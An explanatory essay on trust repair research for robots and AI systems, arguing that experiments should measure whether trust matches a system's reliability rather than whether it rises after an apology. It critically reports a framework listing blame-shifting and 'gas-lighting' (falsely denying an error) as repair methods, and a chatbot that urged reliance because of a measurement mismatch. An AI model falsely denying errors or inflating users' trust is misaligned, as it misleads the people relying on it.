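# Measuring calibration rather than trust level in trust repair experiments

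## How trust repair experiments work and what they count as success

Trust repair is the attempt to restore trust after something has damaged it. The idea comes from research on trust between people, in which psychologists have asked, for instance, whether a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return should apologise or deny it. Robot and AI researchers have borrowed the question because machines make mistakes too, and a person who has seen one fail may stop using it. In their usual experiment, a system works well, fails, gives a message meant to win back trust, and then continues operating, while the researchers measure how much people trust it throughout. If trust rises again after the message, they generally count the repair as a success.

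Esterwood and Robert's 2022 paper, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (human–robot interaction), covers 22 trust repair studies with physical robots. Nineteen examined the effect on trust, which the review counts as including trust-related behaviour such as following a robot's instructions. Only two examined performance, such as how long a task took.

### A typical experiment

*Trust repair in human-agent teams* (Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues, 2021) followed the usual sequence closely. In the experiment, 66 people, most of them students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, played a game that looked like a first-person shooter. The player was short of ammunition and had to get back to base camp without meeting the enemy. A virtual robot accompanied the player and gave advice at three points on the route. The players believed that the robot acted on its own, but an experimenter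 in the next room was operating it.

At the first point, the robot reported enemies and advised players to take shelter. A little later, it told them this advice had been correct, and they filled in a trust questionnaire. At the second point, the robot reported no enemies and advised players to move on. An enemy then appeared, shouting, while the edges of the screen turned red, and players had to shoot their way out. This was the trust violation, the field's term for a failure or act that lowers trust. Players then filled in the questionnaire again.

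To repair trust, the robot then admitted to every group that its advice had been wrong. One group received only this admission, while the others also received an expression of regret, an explanation (the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon, which caused the misclassification), or both. At the third point, the robot again reported enemies and advised shelter, and the players answered the trust questions for the last time. Across the four groups, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 5.06 after the good advice to 4.01 after the bad advice, then rose to 4.44 after the repair message.

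In that last stage, the third piece of advice was correct, but the players gave their final rating before they found this out. Kox and colleagues sensibly chose this order so that new performance feedback would not interfere with the effect of the message. The rise from 4.01 to 4.44 therefore came before the players had any proof that the robot had improved.

Other experiments follow the same outline but change its parts. In *I Don't Believe You*, by Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 82 people played a ten-round tablet game against a small humanoid robot. The robot promised not to use a power-up that freezes the opponent's spaceship, but used it in round 3. It presented this violation to some players as a slip and to others as deliberate, and it either apologised or denied breaking its promise. The researchers recorded whether players froze the robot in return when they got power-ups,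 and gave them a trust questionnaire after the game. Because the study has no trust rating from before the broken promise, it can compare the groups but cannot show how much of the lost trust came back.

### Trust, reliance, compliance and reliability

Most studies of AI now use a definition of trust that comes from Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. The review defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, and it needs a separate name because trust alone does not determine it.

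A driver's trust in a navigation app is their expectation that it will get them to the airport in time. Their reliance is whether they use the app for all, part or none of the journey. Compliance is narrower and means following a particular instruction, such as taking the next left, whether or not the instruction is correct. Reliability is a property of the app. If it picked the quickest route on 45 of the last 50 trips, its reliability for that task over those trips is 90%, whatever the driver thinks of it.

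How much people trust a system often doesn't match how much they use it. A driver lost in a strange city may follow a navigation app they barely trust because they have nothing better, and a driver who trusts the app may leave it off on the way home from work. Lee and See list workload, self-confidence and lack of time among the factors that can affect whether trust leads to use. They also cite evidence that more urgent warnings produce more compliance even when many of the warnings are false alarms, so a rise in compliance need not mean that people trust the system more.

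For this reason, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025) argue in *To Trust or Distrust AI* that a study which records only behaviour has not measured trust. They cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. But a questionnaire does not show what people will do. In the shooter game, Kox and colleagues separately asked players how likely they were to follow each piece of advice. Which repair message players received affected their trust ratings but had no detectable effect on these answers. The answers also recorded only intentions, because nobody had to take shelter when the game resumed.

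### The four repair strategies

A repair strategy is anything the system says or does to restore trust after a violation. Esterwood and Robert sort most of these strategies into four kinds, with an example of each. An apology expresses remorse and admits fault, openly or by implication: "I'm sorry I did that." A denial rejects blame and points to an outside cause: "I didn't mess up ... something else must have happened." An explanation gives the reason for the failure: "I see, my sensors were not calibrated so I missed the object." A promise states good intentions for the future: "I promise I'll do this correctly next time."

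All four come from research on people. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004), the source of the tax-return case, explains why it is hard to choose between an apology and a denial. An apology confirms guilt, which on its own should lower trust, but the regret it expresses signals an intention to behave better. A denial leaves room for the benefit of the doubt but also suggests that there is nothing to correct.

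In practice, repair messages mix these categories. The robot in the tablet game apologised to some players with "I'm so sorry I immobilized you. I pushed the wrong button", then took the blame and assured them it would not happen again. This message combines an apology, an explanation and a promise, so if players respond well to it, researchers cannot tell which part they responded to.

These strategies are also difficult to carry over to machines. A person who promises to do better is the one who will have to act, so the promise may be some evidence of what they will do next. A designer writes a robot's promise in advance, so it is evidence about the robot's future behaviour only if somebody has also changed the software or the sensor. In the shooter game, only the wording differed between the groups.

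### How much trust came back

A simple way to put a number on repair is the recovery share, the part of the lost trust that returns:

recovery share = (trust after repair − trust after failure) ÷ (trust before failure − trust after failure)

A value of 0 means that trust stayed where the failure left it, and a value of 1, or 100%, means that it returned to its level before the failure. The averages in the shooter game give (4.44 − 4.01) ÷ (5.06 − 4.01) = 0.43 ÷ 1.05, or about 41%.

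The figure depends heavily on what the questionnaire measures. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) sent 44 students on two simulated military missions with a partner who was supposed to steer them around explosives. Half had a human partner and half had a robot. On each mission, an explosive went off just ahead. The partner then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had knowingly taken the quickest route to save time. Participants rated the partner's ability and its benevolence (roughly, whether it cared about their interests) on a five-point scale. The study found no difference between human and robotic partners, so the averages below combine them.

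| Explanation given | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation | Recovery share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 38% |
| Sensor error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 100% |
| Deliberate choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 22% |
| Deliberate choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 | −63% |

The same sentence about a weak sensor restored all of participants' lost belief in the partner's good intentions but little more than a third of their lost belief in its competence. The share in the last row is negative because participants thought even worse of the partner's intentions after hearing the explanation that it had exposed them to danger on purpose.

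A recovery share can mislead because it doesn't measure the final level of trust. In the 2021 game, the group that heard both regret and an explanation recovered most steeply, but the group that heard neither finished with higher trust. Whether the combined apology "worked best" therefore depends on whether success means the steepest recovery or the highest final trust. The group that heard both had fallen further after the bad advice, before the robot had said anything different to it. With only 14 to 18 people in each group, chance is the most likely reason for that difference, and a group that scores unusually low on one occasion will tend to score closer to the average on the next, with or without a message.

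Trust can also climb for reasons that have nothing to do with what the system says. The shock wears off, or the system behaves well for a while and people notice. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, showed how strong this second effect can be between people. Their participants received $6 in each round of a game and could keep it or pass it to a partner, in which case it tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to hand back. The experimenters had fixed the partner's moves in advance: nothing back in the first two rounds, $9 in every round after that. Some participants got a promise, an apology or both before the third round, and some got no message. Trust recovered after a run of fair rounds even without a message. A promise made it recover faster. (Where the partner had also lied about its plans in the first two rounds, trust never returned completely,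 whatever the partner said later.)

If every participant in that game had received a promise, the whole recovery would have seemed to come from the promise. To avoid this mistake, an experiment needs a no-repair condition, a group that sees the same failure but gets no repair strategy. The strategy's effect is the difference between the recovery with it and the recovery without it.

Studies of robots do not always include a group that receives no repair message. Every player in the tablet game heard either an apology or a denial, and every mission in the 2025 study came with an explanation, so neither study can show how trust would have changed without one. The 2021 game comes closer, but even its most minimal message said that the advice had been wrong. Kox and colleagues acknowledge that players could have taken this as the robot accepting responsibility, which would make it a small apology.

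### Whether the trust is deserved

None of these measures refers to how good the system is. Lee and See supply the missing term. Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can actually do. They draw it as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, and overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's capability supports, lies above it. Below the diagonal is undertrust, which Lee and See themselves call distrust. (Putting a questionnaire score and a success rate on the same scale takes some work.)

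Trusting automation too much and trusting it too little both do harm. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. They advise designers to design for "appropriate trust not greater trust."

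Trust repair research inherited a different goal. Kim and colleagues defined repair as activities that aim to make a person's trusting beliefs and intentions "more positive" after a violation. This was reasonable for their subject, since someone accused of misconduct may be innocent and deserve to have their reputation restored. Researchers who study robots often name calibrated trust as the ideal, as in the introduction to the 2021 study, but then judge the repair by whether trust ratings went up.

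The players in that study gave their first rating, the 5.06, after a single correct warning. By the second rating they had also seen a dangerous mistake, so it was reasonable for them to think less of the robot. A recovery share of 100% would have meant trusting a robot that had failed once in two attempts as much as one that had never failed. It is also unclear whether the higher ratings in the 2025 missions were justified. Ratings of the partner's ability rose from 2.4 to 3.0 after it explained that its sensor was too weak, although nobody had given it a better one. Knowing the cause, participants may have taken the explosion for a rare miss, but they could just as well have concluded that a weak sensor would miss the next explosive too.

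People who see a very reliable system make one mistake may lose more trust than the mistake justifies, and a message that restores their trust then helps them. The trust ratings look the same when a message restores trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. A return to the earlier level of trust is good only if the system deserved that trust before the failure and still deserves it now.

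## When a return to earlier trust is justified

Whether a system deserves trust depends on what people are trusting it to do. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) calls this the contract. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that contract, so a navigation app can be trustworthy for finding the quickest route but not for avoiding flooded roads. In the explosives experiment, participants could trust the partner to mean well without trusting it to detect explosives.

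### Trust with the right cause

Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Their example is a prediction tool with a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both good interfaces and good models, but a good interface doesn't improve the predictions. Trust based on the tool's looks is unwarranted because it wouldn't change if the predictions got worse, whereas trust based on the tool's record of correct predictions would fall.

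To test whether trust is warranted, researchers measure it, change how trustworthy the system is (by damaging it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right), and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The change to the system must affect something users see or hear, or they can't react to it.

An apology, like the polished interface, can raise trust whether or not the system has improved. Suppose two delivery robots each drop a parcel and apologise in the same words, but an engineer has repaired only one of them, by replacing its worn gripper. If the apology raises trust in both robots equally, the repair did not cause the rise. The owner of the repaired robot may come to no harm, but only through luck. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this case, in which trust in a trustworthy system is unwarranted but will not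 be betrayed.

Trust can be calibrated without being warranted, and vice versa, although some researchers use the two terms interchangeably. A person who rates an 80% reliable robot at 80% because it has a friendly voice is calibrated, but their trust is unwarranted. Someone else might always rate robots 15 points too high but lower the rating whenever a robot gets worse. Their trust tracks changes in reliability, which is called resolution, but they still overtrust the robots. A good repair needs to produce trust that is both warranted and calibrated.

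The same reasoning applies to distrust. If a system cannot keep its contract, Jacovi and colleagues want users to distrust it for that reason. An apology therefore does no harm if it fails to restore trust in a broken robot.

### Repair for undertrust, dampening for overtrust

De Visser, Peeters and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams*, make calibration part of the purpose of repair. They call raising trust that is too low "repair" and lowering trust that is too high "dampening". To dampen trust, a robot might warn that it could perform badly in the current conditions, or its designers might show users its past record and what a failure looks like. De Visser and colleagues also count any mismatch between what people expect of a robot and what they see it do as a trust violation. Under this wider definition, a robot's lucky guess is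 also a violation that calls for dampening.

The right response to a fall in trust depends on how reliable the system is. If a user's trust drops from 90% to 70%, that trust needs repair if the system is 90% reliable, but more dampening if the system is 50% reliable.

The framework's list of repair methods is less careful than its definitions. It includes apologies and explanations, but also playing down an error, blaming somebody else and "gas-lighting", which here means stating that no error occurred. Any of these might raise trust, but falsely denying an error can only make the user's idea of the robot's reliability less accurate. De Visser and colleagues do say that calibration benefits everyone only if the team members are sincere and benevolent, and a robot that denies its error does not meet that condition.

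### Do people overreact to failure?

The best reason to restore trust is that people may overreact to a failure. *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (De Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which this happened. Participants supervised four drones that identified targets automatically. In one condition all four drones were always right, and in another one drone was right only 70% of the time and the other three were always right. Among participants who received information about the drones' accuracy, those with a faulty drone trusted the three perfect ones less than people whose drones were all perfect. They also checked the perfect drones' images more often, which was unnecessary. This is clear undertrust, because those three drones never made a mistake.

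A mathematical model suggests that undertrust can also last. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as the favourable share of a person's evidence about a robot. Each success adds a weight *w*ₛ to the favourable side, and each failure adds a weight *w*_f to the unfavourable side. If the robot's reliability *r* stays constant, trust eventually settles at

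long-run trust = *r w*ₛ ÷ (*r w*ₛ + (1 − *r*) *w*_f)

If successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at the robot's actual reliability. But when Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who had each completed 100 trials with drones, failures generally weighed more than successes. To illustrate the model, they use weights of 20 for a success and 50 for a failure. With those weights, a person's trust in an 80% reliable robot would settle at 16 ÷ 26, or about 62%. More experience wouldn't correct this, because the robot would keep failing at the same rate and each failure would still count for too much, but an accurate message about the robot's record might.

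The gap may be much smaller in practice. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) reports fitted weights of 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure. With these weights, Guo and Yang's formula would put long-run trust in the same robot at 77%. The comparison is rough because the 2024 study updates trust moment by moment instead of after each task.

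When a robot's failures are dangerous, people have good reason to check its work or to demand higher reliability before relying on it. The danger does not justify giving those failures extra weight when estimating how often the robot fails.

Undertrust is a real possibility after a failure, but a steep fall in trust is not enough to show that it has occurred. People also don't necessarily give up on a robot after one mistake. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that, in construction-style tasks, 90% of participants were willing to let the robot try again after one failure and 63% after two.

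Trust may also have been too high to begin with. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, write that people commonly assume machines are perfect until they see one at work or learn what it can do. They suggest this assumption may arise because people focus on the technology's potential benefits. For example, many users trusted ChatGPT's answers before it emerged that the system could invent references. In their account, a machine can regain trust after an error by performing better, but people's blind faith in it does not return. Losing that faith is an improvement if the machine was never perfect.

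Suppose a user believes that a 70% reliable system is right 95% of the time. A failure lowers this belief to 75%, and an apology brings it back to 95%. The recovery share is 100%, but the apology has increased the user's error from 5 percentage points to 25.

### How much trust the record supports

Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as updating probabilities, can show how far trust should return. A Beta distribution can represent a person's belief about an unknown success rate. Beta(8, 2) is roughly the belief of someone who has seen eight successes and two failures, and its mean, the person's best estimate, is 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = 0.80. Each new success adds one to the first number, and each failure adds one to the second.

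Suppose a user's belief about a robot's reliability starts at Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80. The robot then succeeds only 2 times in 10, and the belief becomes Beta(10, 10), with a mean of 0.50. The robot apologises and succeeds in 8 of the next 10 attempts, which moves the belief to Beta(18, 12), with a mean of 0.60. The user has responded correctly to all the evidence, yet their recovery share is only (0.60 − 0.50) ÷ (0.80 − 0.50), or a third. An experimenter looking for a return to 0.80 would conclude that the repair had mostly failed.

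Now suppose that an engineer fixed the robot after the bad spell without telling anyone, and its true reliability is 0.80 again. The user's estimate is 20 points below the robot's actual reliability, but it exactly matches the belief that the record supports. The user cannot know about the repair, and ten good results are not enough to outweigh the earlier failures.

Both benchmarks are useful, for different purposes. A hospital that wants its staff to make good use of a delivery robot should compare their trust with the robot's actual reliability, because undertrust wastes time even when it is reasonable. To judge whether the staff have reacted sensibly, or whether a message has misled them, the hospital should compare their trust with the evidence they had. An empty apology that moved a user's trust from 0.60 to 0.80 would bring it closer to the robot's actual reliability, but it would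 have raised trust just as much if the engineer had never come.

The same arithmetic can make a sharp fall in trust look reasonable, because people who have hardly seen a robot work should change their minds quickly. In the construction-style study, average trust in the delivery task rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and then fell to 57.0 after a failure. If those scores are treated as percentages and a person's starting belief carries about as much weight as two observations, one success would raise their estimate from 65% to about 77%, and one failure would then lower it to about 58%. Averages can hide large differences between individuals, but overreaction isn't needed to explain these figures.

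Guo and Yang's model and the calculation for the hospital robot both assume that reliability stays constant. That assumption fails when a report of a fix is true, because the old failures came from a fault that no longer exists. If the fix removed the whole cause of the bad spell, the user can disregard those ten trials and return to Beta(8, 2) at once. The return of trust to 0.80 is then justified, even without any new successes.

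Users rarely know that such a report is true. The table shows the best estimate for users who believe the report to different degrees. The last two columns cover alternative cases, one where the robot does well after the report and one where it has another bad spell.

| Belief in the report of a fix | After the bad spell | After the report | Then 8 successes in 10 | Or 2 successes in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
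| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| As likely true as false | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Complete | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The user in the middle row learns about the report as well as the robot. Good results raise their confidence in the report from 50% to 76%, and bad results lower it to 5%. A user who fully believes the report cannot revise that belief. After a second bad spell, they still disregard the first one and estimate the robot's success rate at 0.50, although it has succeeded in only 4 of its last 20 attempts.

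### What a repair message tells the user

The value of a repair strategy therefore depends largely on what it tells the user and whether that is true. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve components of an apology and illustrates them with a café server who, distracted by a phone, spills coffee on a customer's book. Saying sorry and expressing regret may comfort the customer. Mentioning the phone tells them why the spill happened, and a resolution to keep the phone away tells them what will change. Putting the phone away is a separate component, which the paper calls demonstration, and is the only one of these that the customer can check on the spot.

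A bare apology from a robot provides little evidence that a return to earlier trust is justified. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes the theory that apologies work by encouraging forgiveness, whereas explanations work by informing people. Forgiveness makes sense when people doubt someone's intentions, but it doesn't help them estimate how often a sensor will miss an explosive. An apology can still be informative if the robot apologises only when it has detected its own error, because it shows that the robot can recognise that kind of mistake. An apology triggered by an experimenter does not show this.

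A denial such as "something else must have happened" is a factual claim. If someone covered the robot's camera, the claim is true, and the failure should not reduce the user's trust in the robot under ordinary conditions. If the camera was clear, the denial encourages the user to ignore good evidence about the robot's reliability.

An explanation can be worth having even when it lowers trust. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time overall but does better for some groups of applicants. Once an explanation shows which groups these are, a loan officer can trust the model for them and ignore it for everyone else. In the same way, learning that a sensor cannot detect small explosives should make people more cautious on some routes and leave their trust unchanged on others. A single rating of overall trust would not capture this benefit.

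A promise to do better is a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites a finding that trust falls more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler repair strategies. The table suggests that this happens because the promise had raised trust, leaving it further to fall, though people may also feel betrayed. After a second bad spell, trust falls from 0.65 to 0.40 for a user who half believed the report of a fix, and from 0.50 to 0.40 for one who ignored it.

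### Objections to calibration as the goal

Some researchers think calibration is too narrow a goal, or the wrong one. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee argue that giving people information to calibrate their trust will not be enough for people and AI to work well together in the long run. Calibration research began with operators supervising machines that had well-defined tasks. In more complicated work, people have to make hard decisions with incomplete information, and more information can overwhelm them. Chiou and Lee want systems to have "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what is needed and respond usefully as situations change.

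This is a fair criticism of experiments in which a robot recites one message and the participant can only rate it. A more responsive robot might let the person question its advice or take over the task. But responsivity does not remove the need for calibration. One of Chiou and Lee's five working criteria is that a machine lacking the resources for a task should say so in good time, and that information keeps trust in line with ability. A robot could also be attentive and adaptable but still be wrong about where the explosives are. Researchers cannot yet use responsivity as a replacement measure. Chiou and Lee know of no existing instrument for assessing it and are still developing their own.

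Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, object that calibration requires a correct answer to compare trust with. They describe a hiker at a foggy fork in the trail with a thunderstorm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which it is. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures their head. The tool deserved trust about distance, but distance was not the hiker's only problem. Perhaps the hiker should have waited, turned back or called someone with more experience.

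Benk and Sokol call situations like this "large-world" problems, in which people do not know all the possible outcomes or even what they want. In a "small-world" problem, the options and outcomes are clear. Benk and Sokol accept that calibration is useful for small-world problems but object to researchers applying it everywhere.

Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract partly resolves this objection. The tool was trustworthy for finding the shorter path, but the hiker relied on it to find a safe way through the storm. A fuller contract would have made the difference clear. Nobody can write down every relevant condition in advance, though, so the objection still holds for open-ended advice about, say, a career or a medical treatment with uncertain effects. Most trust repair experiments don't involve such advice. The robot in the shooter game, for example, was either right or wrong about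 the enemy, and researchers can count how often such a robot is right. Where they can't count this, they also have no grounds for treating a rise in trust as a success, so the hiker's case is at least as much of a problem for experiments that aim to restore trust as for those that aim to calibrate it.

A different objection is that distrust is more than a low level of trust. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, point out that making people less willing to rely on a system reduces their use of its good advice as well as its bad advice. To avoid overtrust, people need to recognise particular reasons not to rely on it. A survey by Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, draws on a theory in which trust and distrust are separate dimensions. Someone can be high on both, as when a manager gives a colleague an important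 job and carefully checks the results. An apology might then make users less watchful, a harm that a trust questionnaire would not reveal.

The evidence for two separate dimensions is thin. Visser and colleagues acknowledge that empirical tests are scarce and that much of the work repeats common-sense assumptions. But their practical point doesn't depend on the theory. Suppose a system gives ten pieces of advice, eight right and two wrong. A user who trusts it at exactly 80% and follows eight pieces at random will, on average, reject 1.6 good ones and follow 1.6 bad ones. Another user with the same overall trust might spot the two mistakes and follow only the other eight. Measuring the calibration of overall trust would not distinguish these users, so a repair experiment also has to record which advice people follow.

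## Comparing trust ratings with measured reliability

To decide whether someone trusts a system too much, researchers have to compare that person's trust with the system's reliability, but the two are usually measured in different units. Suppose a participant rates a robot 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire, and the robot is right 80% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%. Since the lowest possible answer is 1, a researcher could also calculate (5 − 1) ÷ (7 − 1) and get 67%. The participant never estimated how often the robot would be right, and may have meant only that it was pretty good for a robot, so the fact that both figures are below 80% doesn't show undertrust.

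The conversion gives odd results even for a system with a perfect record. Scharowski and colleagues showed 1,485 people videos of AI systems, one working well and one failing. In one video, a chatbot correctly answered easy questions, such as whether a mouse is smaller than an elephant. Its average trust rating was 4.57 out of 7, or 60% by the second method. Subtracting this from the chatbot's 100% success rate gives 40 percentage points of undertrust. The same viewers gave it an average of 5.49, or 75%, on another seven-point trust questionnaire, which would reduce the gap to 25 points. They also had good reason not to trust the chatbot fully, since it may still fail at harder questions.

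### Undertrust from mismatched scales

In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) ran into this problem with a working chatbot. Their software tracked the user's trust and the chatbot's trustworthiness as scores between 0 and 1, and responded when the gap between them grew too large. Fifteen people used the chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks.

The chatbot's score started at 0.925, which was the underlying language model's result on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The user's starting score came from a questionnaire, with each answer from 1 to 7 converted by the formula (answer − 1) ÷ 6. These scores averaged 0.658, so the software classed all 15 people as undertrusting before they had asked the chatbot anything.

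A user needed an average answer above 6 out of 7 to avoid the undertrust label. Participants' stated intention to trust the chatbot averaged 5.0, so they were hardly suspicious of it. Some questions asked about privacy concerns and risk aversion, and the scoring counted more worried people as more trusting. The software responded to undertrust with a standard message that the system performed well in general and that users could rely on it. A mismatch between two scales could therefore lead a system to encourage reliance for no good reason.

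Ding and colleagues recognise that the initial undertrust came from a measurement mismatch and that nobody has validated the comparison between the two scores. Putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 did not give them the same meaning. A model's MMLU score is also a poor predictor of how often it will be right about, say, an employment dispute.

### What trust questionnaires measure

Trust questionnaires can still detect large differences. In Scharowski and colleagues' video experiment, a chatbot that claimed 50 was bigger than 5,000 received an average trust rating of 2.00, compared with 4.57 for the faultless chatbot. People trusted the better chatbot more, but the ratings don't show whether they trusted either one the right amount.

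Scharowski and colleagues tested the most widely used questionnaire in research on trust in AI, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Seven of its 12 items concern trust and five concern distrust. Jian, Bisantz and Drury found that the two sets of answers were almost perfect opposites, with a correlation of about −0.95, and concluded that both measured the same thing. In the new data the correlation was −0.70. A statistical model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted clearly better than a model with one factor, although its fit was still poor by one of the usual criteria. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting two scores and never combining them. They acknowledge that people may respond differently to negatively worded items, in which case the second factor comes from the wording. Either way, the combined total is hard to interpret and cannot serve as a probability.

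Other questionnaires separate trust in a robot's performance from moral trust, such as trust in its sincerity. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), 14 volunteers completed such a questionnaire after each stage of an interaction with a robot. After the violation, moral trust fell clearly, while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), though a sample this small could miss a real drop. Total trust rose again after the repair, but much of that rise could reflect a better opinion of the robot's sincerity, with little change in how often people expect it to be right. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly reports that participants felt better about the interaction after the robot's apologetic expressions, but their beliefs about its reliability and capabilities only partly recovered.

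### When ratings and behaviour disagree

If ratings are hard to interpret, researchers might prefer to watch what people do. *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (Romeo, Torre and colleagues, 2025) used both methods and reports opposite results. Sixty people guided Pepper, a humanoid robot, through a maze to find a treasure. They sat in the next room and saw only what was in front of the robot. Half heard Pepper's usual childlike voice, and half heard a more natural adult voice. At each junction Pepper recommended a direction, and at certain fixed points the recommendation led to a dead end. Pepper then blamed its sensors, promised to do better or denied that it was at fault. According to the paper's summary, people trusted the adult voice more in the game but the usual voice more in the questionnaire.

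The detailed results show a weaker conflict. Participants followed 450 of 528 recommendations in the usual voice and 448 of 526 in the adult voice, which is 85% in both cases. The voices differed only in combination with particular repair messages:

| Repair message | Advice followed, usual voice | Advice followed, adult voice |
|---|---|---|
| Blames sensors | 88% | 87% |
| Promises to do better | 87% | 79% |
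| Denies fault | 81% | 90% |

Romeo and colleagues report an advantage for the adult voice that is about the size of the difference in the last row, so it probably applies only to the people who heard a denial. Among those who heard a promise, the usual voice did better.

The questionnaire didn't show an overall preference for either voice. The group that heard the robot blame its sensors in the usual voice gave the highest ratings, but followed the advice about as often as the group that heard the same message in the adult voice. The two measures therefore disagree, but less than the summary suggests, and with only ten people in each group the disagreement could easily be due to chance.

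Participants followed the robot as often after its second mistake as before it, and 53 of the 60 said they had regained their trust in it. Romeo and colleagues conclude that all three repair messages worked. But the experiment had no condition without a repair message, and the stakes were low (an extra supermarket voucher), so the mistakes may not have reduced trust much in the first place. Neither the ratings nor the 85% figure shows whether people trusted the robot too much, because that depends on how often it was right.

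### Asking for an estimate

The simplest way around the unit problem is to ask people how often they expect the system to be right, for example, "Out of the next 100 recommendations, how many do you think will be correct?" The answer is in the same units as reliability. If a user says 90 and the system is right 80% of the time, the user overestimates its reliability by 10 percentage points.

People can often answer such questions sensibly. Yu (2019) gave people a simple decision-support system and varied its accuracy. Users started with different levels of trust, but with repeated use their trust moved towards the system's accuracy. It rose for systems that were right more than 70% of the time and fell for less accurate ones. Users were generally also good at estimating how well the systems performed and telling them apart.

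In an online study reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 418 people in the UK the results of an AI system that checks skin lesions for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each of 15 cases, participants used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction, how trustworthy it seemed and how accurate they thought it was. The most accurate tenth of participants earned a bonus. Answers to the three questions were strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.93. An estimate of accuracy may therefore capture most of what people mean when they say they trust a prediction, although people may also tend to repeat their answers when given three similar sliders for the same case.

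Ventura and colleagues found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases. Their participants did not see the correct diagnoses, so they had little way of learning how often the system was right, which may explain why the result differs from Yu's.

An estimate of reliability doesn't cover all of trust. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, which shape intentions, which shape behaviour. An estimate of reliability is a belief, whereas trust is an attitude with an emotional side. A passenger may believe correctly that an automated car almost never crashes and still feel nervous in it. An estimate also doesn't show whether people think a partner cares about their safety, which mattered in the explosives experiment. Researchers interested in those reactions still need a questionnaire, but they shouldn't subtract reliability from its score.

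The question has to be about future recommendations, because a repair message is supposed to change what people expect next. Asking how many of the last ten recommendations were right mainly tests memory.

Researchers also have to decide which measure of reliability to compare trust ratings with. Suppose that 10 of 100 lesions are melanomas, and that a system catches five of them and correctly clears all 90 harmless lesions. Its accuracy is 95%, but its recall, the share of melanomas it catches, is only 50%. A user who rates it at 90% underestimates its accuracy by 5 points but overestimates its recall by 40. When Ventura and colleagues compared trust with several such measures, slider ratings came closest to the system's accuracy on the cases people had seen, while scores from a general trust questionnaire mostly came closest to recall. They suspect that these matches were coincidental.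 Choosing the best-fitting measure afterward would make almost any group look calibrated, so researchers need to choose one in advance and tell participants which kind of success to estimate.

### Signed and absolute error

Once trust and reliability are in the same units, the simplest score is the signed error:

signed error = user's estimate − system's reliability

A positive value means overtrust and a negative value means undertrust. The absolute error is the same number without its sign. Both measure calibration in Lee and See's sense.

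Suppose a system is right 60% of the time throughout an experiment. A user estimates its reliability at 90% before seeing it fail, 55% after the failure and 88% after an apology.

| Stage | Estimate | Signed error | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 90% | +30 points | 30 points |
| After the failure | 55% | −5 points | 5 points |
| After the apology | 88% | +28 points | 28 points |

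The failure had brought the user's trust rating close to the measured reliability, and the apology reversed nearly all of that correction. In a conventional analysis, this would count as an excellent repair, because the recovery share is (88 − 55) ÷ (90 − 55), or 94%.

With the same three estimates, the apology would be useful if the system were right 90% of the time, because the user's error would shrink from 35 points to 2. The apology brings the user closer to the truth only if the system's reliability is above 71.5%, the midpoint between 55% and 88%.

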